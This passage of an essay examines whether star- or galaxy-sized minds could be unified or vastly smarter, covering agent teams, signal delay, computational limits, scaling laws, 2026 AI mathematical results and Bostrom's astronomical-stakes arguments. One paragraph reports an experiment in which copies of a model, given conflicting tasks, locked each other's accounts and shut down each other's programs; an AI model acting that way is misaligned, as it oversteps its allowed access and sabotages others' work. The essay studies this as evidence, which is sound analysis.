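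The position of the cut matters. According to *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, patients who lost the rear part of the bundle showed this disconnection, but finding it in those who lost only part of the front took special tests. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small strip at the back to avoid complications. BT did about as well as people with intact brains on tasks that normally reveal a split.

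BT's case suggests that a mind can stay unified with much less wiring than it normally has. This helps the case for large minds, since Zeus would have to use long links sparingly. However, BT's remaining fibres still carried signals in milliseconds. No patient has had delays of minutes or years between the two halves of the brain, so this evidence doesn't show whether a mind could stay unified despite such delays.

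The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists generally think that consciousness depends on how matter is organised. Most would accept that an intelligent alien could be conscious even if its brain consisted of separate parts exchanging signals. The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and as a whole it responds to threats, monitors itself and describes itself. Schwitzgebel could find no principled reason to count the alien as conscious but not the country. Some theories have a rule that would exclude the country, such as that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts, but he considers such rules arbitrary.

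Signal delay is not a good reason to exclude the United States as a possible single mind. An electronic signal crosses the country in about 0.02 seconds, while a person needs a second or more to understand a message and answer it. The ratio of crossing time to response time is therefore about 0.02, much lower than a brain's. The more obvious difference from a brain is bandwidth, since speech carries only a few dozen bits a second.

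If Schwitzgebel is right, a Matrioshka brain could easily be conscious as a whole, but that wouldn't make it a single agent. A conscious galaxy might be no more unified than the United States, where states sue the federal government and each new president reverses some of the last one's policies.

### What large teams of AI agents can do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, such as editing files. Teams of agents are the closest thing anyone has built to a mind made of smaller minds. Messages between agents usually arrive in a fraction of a second, while each step of their work takes seconds, so these teams show how well the agents can coordinate when signal delay is hardly a problem.

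Separate agents can work together very well on the right task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. The first attempts in that earlier project had failed because agents lost track of each other's work. The new team used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

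Many tasks don't divide into pieces as neatly as proofs do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same computing budget. The best teams did 81 percent better on financial analysis, but every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse on planning in the game *Minecraft*. A single agent could make an item in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team gave the work to three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent can see everything it has done so far, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses part of it.

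Amdahl's law sets a limit that better messages cannot remove. If a fraction p of a fixed task can run in parallel, n workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95 percent of a task can be done in parallel, the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 20. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on programming tasks with teams of up to five agents. Teams became faster when the subtasks were independent and gained almost no speed when most subtasks depended on one another. By the same formula, the 2 × 10³³ nodes of Uranos would finish such a task only 20 times as fast as one node. They could work on an astronomical number of other tasks at the same time, as one would expect of a society.

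Communication also takes more work in larger teams. A team of eight has 28 possible pairs, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave web-development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. This measures the agents' workload, not the quality of their work, and Martin's team shows that eight is not a general limit. That team had a leader and a database, so its agents did not all have to write to one another.

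*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but have more trouble with long-lived equals that have their own goals. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that when each agent held only part of the information needed for a decision, even the best groups chose correctly only about 85 percent of the time, less often than one agent that had all of it. Information in a giant mind would always be divided among its parts in this way.

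These failures may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that most teams so far have relied on clever prompts, and that developers will train agents to cooperate. Martin's results suggest that progress can be quick. But training cannot make signals travel faster than light, and the shared database kept 1,000 agents organised because they could all consult it almost immediately. In Uranos, an agent would typically wait 22 minutes for an answer. In a galaxy, an entry from the far side would be 100,000 years out of date when it arrived. The agents would have to wait for agreement or act on different versions of the facts.

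### Would distant copies keep the same goals?

A galactic mind could avoid much of the communication between its parts if every part were a copy of the same program. The philosopher Susan Schneider begins a 2024 article with H. G. Wells's proposal for a "World Brain", a store of all human knowledge that could exist "exactly and fully" in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa at once. Copies at every star might likewise pursue the same goals without exchanging messages.

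Copying errors would be the easiest danger to control. Tegmark, in *Our Next Billion Years*, imagines a probe that travels ten light-years in 20 years, then spends ten years building the next probes. Crossing the galaxy would take 10,000 such hops and 300,000 years. If each hop had a one in 10,000 chance of altering the probes' goals, the goals would reach the far side unaltered only 37 percent of the time. But in Tegmark's scheme, the probes receive detailed blueprints by radio or laser from their home civilisation, so they need not copy from copies, and they could check the blueprints for errors with methods that computers already use.

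A giant mind that learned would learn different things in different places. It could keep its goals for billions of years by never changing its views, but it would then cope badly with surprises. Tegmark thinks that some civilisations might have goals that are "essentially immutable", like those of a fundamentalist cult, while others might change theirs when they heard a good enough argument. If a civilisation open to argument spanned a galaxy, a persuasive idea could spread no faster than light, so distant regions might disagree for 100,000 years before it reached them.

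Identical programs can also have conflicting interests. If two copies each have the goal "control as much matter as possible", they will compete for the same star. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model had to translate the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without being told about the others. Some locked the others' accounts and shut down their programs. This shows that a common origin is not enough to make agents cooperate, but not that identical goals drift apart, because the researchers had given the copies incompatible tasks.

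Agents with separate loyalties had trouble even with everyday tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested four situations where several people shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget. A galactic leader would have a harder job, because it would learn of a rebellion 10,000 light-years away 10,000 years after it began, and any response would take at least another 10,000 years to arrive.

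Competition could also make the copies diverge. If a few settlements gave expansion a higher priority than the original plan called for, they would reach empty stars first and launch more probes. Their descendants could dominate the frontier even if such changes were rare.

Copies that did stay alike would tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how many agents in a team add independent evidence. In the worst case, that number reaches a ceiling, and further agents add nothing new. A galaxy of perfect copies might therefore be united but not much wiser than a small group of them.

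### A single plan for a galaxy

A galaxy could still follow one plan despite signal delay. A civilisation could write detailed instructions before it expanded, including what to do in various emergencies, and each settlement could carry them out alone. Holden Karnofsky, in the e-book of his blog Cold Takes, raises the possibility that events this century could lead to "highly stable civilizations that populate our entire galaxy for billions of years". Such civilisations would not have to be single minds, though each settlement would need some way to resist change.

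The instructions could not cover everything, and a joint decision across the galaxy about something new would take at least about 100,000 years. Anyone arguing about a galactic overmind therefore has to specify what kind of unity the argument requires. If the overmind only has to fill the galaxy with a particular kind of machine, fixed instructions might be enough, provided that the copies stay loyal. If it has to negotiate, change its strategy or concentrate its whole intelligence on an opponent, the argument requires communication that physics does not allow.

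The same limit applies to anything an overmind might do to a human being. To answer a new question within one second, it could use only hardware within half a light-second, which is less than half the distance to the Moon. Over an 80-year human life, it could consult machines up to 40 light-years away, a region containing roughly a thousand of the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars. Machines farther away could contribute only answers they had already sent.

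## What more computing power buys: mathematics and measurements

Signal delay is a much smaller obstacle within one star system than across a galaxy, so a single star's computer is a fairer test of how much extra computing power helps. Scharf and Witkowski estimated that a shell at the heat limit could do about 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, while a billion-watt data centre in 2026 does roughly 10²¹. Even a shell that fell short of that limit by a factor of a thousand would have 10²⁰ times the data centre's computing power. That advantage would be overwhelming on some tasks and barely noticeable on others.

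### Trying every possibility

The crudest way to use a huge computer is to try every possible answer. An encryption key is a secret string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys of 128 bits. A shell taking 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ steps a second could try them all in 26 millionths of a second, even if each trial took 10,000 steps. For 256-bit keys it would need about 3 × 10²² years, even at one step per trial, and the Sun has about 5 × 10⁹ years left. Using every star in the galaxy would shorten the search to about a trillion years. Having 10²⁰ times as much computing power lets a codebreaker search keys that are 66 bits longer.

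A better method can save far more than that. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm would let a quantum computer find one key among N possibilities in about √N trials. If every node in Sandberg's swarm Uranos were a perfect quantum computer, the swarm could find a 256-bit key in about 200 years at one step per trial, or two million years at 10,000 steps per trial. A codebreaker may also find a flaw in the cipher and skip the search. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November that the AI companies had made major discoveries of this sort (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had used computers on Earth to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

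Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A table recording whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss would take about 10⁴⁵ bits, a millionth of Uranos's memory. A computer fills in such a table by working backwards from the checkmates, and Uranos could make one pass over every position in less than a second. Completing the table would take more than a thousand passes, because some endings with only seven pieces take over 500 moves to win. If signals had to cross Uranos during each pass, the calculation would take a week or more.

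A computer using the finished table would play perfectly, but it might not win many games. Most experts expect perfect play by both sides to end in a draw, and the best correspondence players, who are allowed to use chess programs, already draw nearly every game. From the usual starting position, a star-sized computer would probably score only slightly more than half the points against a good program on a laptop.

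Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many to list in a table. In the Sun's remaining lifetime, the shell could examine only one in every 10¹⁰⁶ of them. But in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, with a modest cluster of computers, because it had learned which few moves were worth considering.

### Fast methods and hard problems

Some problems that seem to require an exhaustive search can be solved much faster. Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) recounts how Jack Edmonds found a fast method in 1965 for matching, the problem of pairing up as many compatible items as possible. An exhaustive search would list every set of pairs and pick the largest, but the number of sets grows exponentially. A hundred people can pair off in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways, too many for the shell to list before the Sun dies. The number of steps in Edmonds's method grows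 roughly as the fourth power of the number of people. For a hundred people, that is about 100 million steps, which a phone can do in a second or so.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. The class NP contains those for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, whether or not it can efficiently find one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group of 300.

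A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Tens of thousands of known problems, including two in the table below, are related so that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. The running times for Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman are the best known, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

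| Task | Running time grows as | What 10²⁰ times the computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a list of n items | n | A list 10²⁰ times as long |
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n^2.25 | Matrices about 770 million times as wide |
| Subset Sum: finding numbers in a list of n that add up to a target | 2^(n/2) | 133 more numbers |
| Travelling Salesman: finding the shortest tour of n cities | 2ⁿ | 66 more cities |

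The last two rows are about exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. In 2006 researchers found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, which was possible because the problem had structure they could exploit. A delivery company can accept a route that is a few percent too long. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of practical problems that require a fast method for all of NP. NP-hardness is therefore a poor argument that superintelligence is impossible, though it is a better argument against expecting a giant mind to find the perfect answer to every puzzle.

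On 3 December 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question. Fortnow believes that they differ and does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson feels that a proof "is not far", having changed his mind after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. He put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). If he is wrong and a practical method for solving NP problems exists, it would make laptops far more powerful as well as giant minds.

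In October, OpenAI had already overturned a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and held that the time needed for the worst cases must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero. OpenAI proved that there is a method whose running time grows more slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that this method is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A star-sized computer could not hold an input large enough to benefit, since Uranos could store only about 10⁵¹ bits.

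### A limit for a mind of any size

A proof can show limits on what any possible mind can do, including minds that know methods we have not thought of. The best new example concerns matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to 2.371, and many expected the true minimum to be 2, since any method has to produce n² numbers.

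The minimum exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. OpenAI published a method with that exponent in October 2026 and, on 24 November, proved that no method can have a lower one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. Anyone with a faster method could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so a faster method cannot exist.

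OpenAI's paper also gives a lower limit for every size of matrix. Any procedure that uses only arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices, not counting additions. For matrices a million wide, that is 1.6 × 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁸ for the schoolbook method, so the most that any such procedure could reduce the count is a factor of about 63,000. A galactic overmind could do the multiplications faster than we can, or do more of them at once, but it would still need at least that minimum number.

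The theorem covers exact products of arbitrary matrices. A mind could still use approximations, exploit matrices that are mostly zeros, or find a way to think that needs fewer matrices. The theorem's firm limit on this one operation therefore places almost no limit on intelligence as a whole.

### Intelligence with unlimited computing

Mathematicians have also defined what an agent could do if computing cost nothing. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one such agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each moment it would:

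1. consider every computer program that might be producing what it observes;
2. discard the programs that contradict its observations so far;
3. give each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more;
4. choose the action with the highest average future reward under those weights, assuming that it will also choose its later actions this way.

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The score of an agent π is

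Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

The weights in the formula add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If an agent scored 0.5, no other agent could be more than twice as intelligent by this measure. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a poor choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly. The measure shows that a general definition of intelligence can have an upper limit, but we can't use it to work out how far below that limit people are.

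Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute what every program will eventually output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can work out in general whether a program will finish. Hutter described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for t steps, which takes about t × 2^l steps per decision. If the shell made one decision a second and ran each program for a million steps, it could consider programs of up to 136 bits, or 17 characters of text. If it spent the rest of the Sun's life on one decision, the limit would rise to 24 characters.

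### What scaling laws measure

AI developers adjust a large neural network little by little to reduce its errors, rather than listing every possible program. A scaling law relates the error that remains to the resources used. For language models, this error is called the loss. It is an average over many tokens (words or parts of words), and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next.

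In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation used to train it. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by 11 percent. If that trend continued, 10²⁰ times as much would reduce it to a tenth.

It cannot continue that far, because no reader can predict every word of a text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this in their formula:

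loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94. Only 0.25 of that was removable. With 10²⁰ times the computing power, divided in the best way between N and D, the removable part would shrink by a factor of about 1,200 and the total would be almost exactly 1.69.

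The training would take about 10²³ tokens. Epoch AI has estimated that humans have written about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens of public text, so a star-sized computer would run out of text long before it ran out of computing power. It could generate more text to train on, which works well where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

Loss does not measure ability, so a fall from 1.94 to 1.69 could matter more than its size suggests. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the last small improvements come from the hard ones, such as the next line of a difficult proof. Researchers fitted these formulas to a range of computing power much narrower than a factor of 10²⁰. Nobody knows whether the formulas hold over the whole range, or what a model at the far end could do.

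Developers can also use computing power to let a trained model think for longer. In December 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet reported that OpenAI's model o3 had solved 75.7 percent of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test he designed. With 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5 percent, roughly halving its failures.

A simple model shows why thinking time has diminishing returns. Suppose a proof needs a chain of ideas, the AI has a one in ten chance of hitting on each, and it can check only the finished proof. Then 10²⁰ times as many attempts would extend the chain it can find by 20 ideas. If better training raised the chance to one in two, the same number of attempts would find a chain more than three times as long. An AI that can check each idea separately does much better still, because it doesn't have to guess the whole chain at once.

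The gains from better algorithms and from more computing power are hard to separate. Earlier researchers had estimated that new algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain when they tested the improvements on small models. Most of the rest came from switching to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power, so a star-sized computer running the algorithms of 2012 would waste most of its power.

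### The problems solved in 2026

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of these zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

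*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) records that one independent program checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Finding the proof by brute force would have been hopeless, because even a computing shell around the Sun could list every text only up to 32 characters long before the star died, assuming 100 possible characters in each position.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof and complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much he used. This is a fair objection to accounts that credit insight alone, but the amount was tiny by the standards of a star. Even if Claude had occupied an entire billion-watt data centre for the 98 days between Anthropic's August post and the completion of the proof, it would have used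 only as much energy as the Sun emits in about 20 trillionths of a second. The Sun takes less than two millionths of a second to emit as much energy as humanity uses in a year.

Some of the year's other results depended even more clearly on a new idea. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For almost 70 years they knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model ruled out five by showing that any five-colouring would imply a better-behaved one, which could not exist. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, mistakenly assumed that the model had searched for a bigger network.

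These results weaken two opposite arguments. Anyone who thought that human ability was near the limit now has to explain a proof that the best mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. The argument that minds can surpass ours no longer needs a star-sized computer as its example, because a data centre with 10²⁰ times less computing power was enough.

Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's October release solved 372 open problems, under 10 percent of those the company had tried. These results don't show what more computing power would add. Some of the remaining problems may need ten times the computing power, some may need an idea that a slightly better model would have, and some may have no proof.

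### What thinking alone cannot supply

A mind that only thinks is unusually well suited to mathematics, because all the evidence is already available. Outside mathematics, the answer may depend on a fact that the mind doesn't have. Suppose someone encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is as long as the message, then destroys the key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that seeing the encrypted text leaves every possible message of that length exactly as likely as it was before, so even AIXI could not decrypt it.

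Yudkowsky argued in the other direction in *That Alien Message* (2008), writing that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Perhaps it would, since thinking of hypotheses takes only computation. But near the Earth's surface the predictions of general relativity differ from those of Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. That is far too little for a webcam to detect, so the superintelligence would need a better instrument to find out which theory was right. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that relativity might not be its leading hypothesis.

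In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasting further ahead requires far more precise measurements. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that uncertainty about the planets' positions grows about tenfold every 10 million years, so an error of 15 metres today grows to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. Measuring the planets' positions 10²⁰ times as precisely would extend the forecast by only 200 million years. Weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, however precise the measurements.

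Chaos limits long-range forecasts much more than it limits control, so a mind that can act can work around some of the limits on prediction. A pilot in gusty air, for example, doesn't need to predict each gust, because she can correct the aircraft's course after the gust hits.

Experiments also take time. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts the result. If a project involves two years of thinking and eight years of trials, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it from ten years to eight. Better thinking can save more time if it leads to fewer and better trials, or replaces them. DeepMind's AlphaFold replaced much of the slow laboratory work of finding the shapes of proteins, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

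### Chollet and Kelly against Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In 2017 two essays attacked the idea that intelligence could grow far beyond ours. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and that nobody had shown it could increase without limit. He asked what evidence there was that humans were not already at the maximum. He also mocked "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve problems that require experiments. Chollet, in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argued that intelligence is specialised for particular situations and that most human ability lies in our civilisation and its tools. He wrote that science already improves itself, yet advances only at a steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

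Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected better returns. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the disagreement as an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort and skill put into improving a system's intelligence, and recalcitrance is how difficult that improvement is. Suppose an AI does the work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, as Chollet expected. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, intelligence grows only with the square root of time. Neither side had a good way of measuring recalcitrance.

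Kelly's question about the maximum now has an answer, at least in mathematics. He could reply that he always expected machines to beat us on particular dimensions, as calculators do, but the same models are also useful for very different work. Fortnow asked Claude to build a web page cataloguing OpenAI's results, and Sutherland ran his checks on the Riemann proof with Anthropic's programming tool. This versatility also counts against Chollet's claim that intelligence is specialised.

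Progress in theoretical computer science counts against Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. In October, Fortnow thought the field might have advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. That pace may not last, especially if the AI solved the easier problems first. Chollet was right that civilisation matters, because Claude's proof drew on ideas that mathematicians had built up over generations. But every new copy of a model starts with all of that knowledge, a small part of which takes a new mathematician years to learn.

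The other side also made mistakes. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project might find a few key insights and leave the rest of the world far behind. So far, the leading companies have stayed close together. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day with similar techniques, and both relied on enormous amounts of computing power.

Kelly's attack on thinkism has held up best, and the disagreement is now about how many problems resemble mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. A computer can check the Riemann proof in half an hour, but testing an idea in AI research with a full-sized training run can occupy a data centre for months. Researchers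 can save time by testing ideas on small models first, although Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such tests would have greatly underestimated the transformer.

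## Arguments that use giant minds as ceilings, stakes and safety tests

People who bring up star-sized minds in arguments about AI usually do so to support another claim, such as that human intelligence is not the maximum, that the future could contain an enormous number of people, or that an AI should be safe however powerful it becomes. They seldom propose building such a mind. Star-sized minds may turn out to be impossible, so it matters how much each argument depends on them.

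### Is human intelligence the maximum?

The argument that it is not has three premises:

1. A human brain does a limited amount of computing, on about 20 watts.
2. Physics allows machines that do far more.
3. With the right program, a machine that does more computing can be more intelligent.

Therefore a mind more intelligent than any human is possible.

One example is enough to show that something is possible, and the least ambitious example is the easiest to defend. A machine that thought like a very capable person, but ten times faster and without getting tired, would be enough. A Matrioshka brain would need the same good program and efficient hardware, and its builders would also have to dismantle planets. Using it as the example therefore makes the argument more vivid but no stronger, and it lets sceptics shift the discussion to side issues such as orbital collisions.

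In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make an argument that doesn't need the star. The supplement's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a chip needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse, then at a billion switches a second it could still get through a million impulses a second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron. This compares only speed, and it doesn't show how many transistors a mind would need or what program they should run.

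Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, saw "substantial reason to think" that affordable machines could already outpace people at human tasks, given the right software. He had in mind a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a billion-watt data centre now does about a million times as much. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that physics may stop human brains from evolving into much more powerful ones. For instance, nerve fibres that are too thin fire at random, a limit that chips don't share, though they have others.

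The third premise is the most open to attack. Like Kelly, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, and accept that extra hardware will not always help. They reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans still far outdo chimpanzees. This shows that two kinds of mind can differ greatly in ability, but not that computing power would produce the difference. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is better evidence, because mathematicians working without AI had failed to find one.

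According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, Davis also objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. He may be right, but the conclusion above isn't about power. Getting from "smarter minds are possible" to "smarter minds would take over" requires further premises.

The ceiling argument doesn't show when a smarter mind will arrive, how anyone will make it, or how far above us the best possible mind would be. Someone in 1950 who knew how much power the Sun produces and the brain uses could have reached the same conclusion from the same premises, so the argument cannot be used to predict dates. But within those limits it is a good argument, and it would still hold if star-sized minds were impossible.

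### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, used a star's computing power in a different way, to estimate how many people could live in the future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unused starlight could support people whose lives are worth living.
2. Failing to create such a life is a loss, whenever it would have been lived and however many other people exist.
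3. Settling the stars a few decades late would lose a tiny share of those lives, while extinction would lose them all.

Therefore someone who wants as much total happiness as possible should try to prevent extinction before trying to speed up technology.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, each with a computer doing 10⁴² operations a second, a figure from Bradbury's manuscript on Matrioshka brains. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, each star could run 10²⁵ people and the supercluster 10³⁸. With lives of about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For people who don't like the idea of simulated minds, Bostrom also considered ten billion biological humans around each star, which would still mean a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

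At 10²⁵ people per star, each person would get about 38 watts of sunlight, nearly twice what a human brain uses, so the figure is less extravagant than it looks.

By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was counting a much larger region and a much better computer. Pablo (2022), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the number of stars that humanity could eventually reach as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Taking the upper figure, the sum is

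10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations a second × 10¹⁸ seconds = 10⁸⁵ operations.

The middle number is what a Dyson sphere could do close to the Landauer limit, and it is 100,000 times the figure Bostrom used in 2003. He equated the total, which he called humanity's "cosmic endowment", with 10⁵⁸ simulated lives. That implies 10²⁷ operations per life. Other estimates of the brain's computing give very different answers:

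| Operations a second for one mind | Where the estimate comes from | 100-year lives from 10⁸⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, scaling up from the retina | 3 × 10⁶¹ |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom in 2003 | 3 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Implied by *Superintelligence* | 10⁵⁸ |
| 8 × 10²⁰ | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, counting each bit | 4 × 10⁵⁴ |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly ten million. An even bigger uncertainty is whether a simulated person would be conscious. If not, the relevant figure is Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, which Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* gives as at least 10³⁵. All of these numbers describe how many people the universe could support, not how many are predicted to exist.

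Bostrom's conclusion about safety doesn't depend on any of these totals. Suppose a settled future would last L years, with the same number of lives in each year. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/L of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains at least 1 percent of it. The number of lives per year cancels out of the comparison. If L is a billion years, one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, the minimum Bostrom gave.

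### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The totals do matter when someone compares preventing extinction with a project of fixed value, such as curing a disease. If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, lowering the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ saves 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the present population. If a scheme's promoter can describe a big enough future, anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities and values would have to choose that scheme over every ordinary good cause, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

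Bostrom himself made fun of this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical number of happy days in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small he thinks the chance is, the mugger can raise the offer until handing over the wallet seems to have a higher expected value than keeping it.

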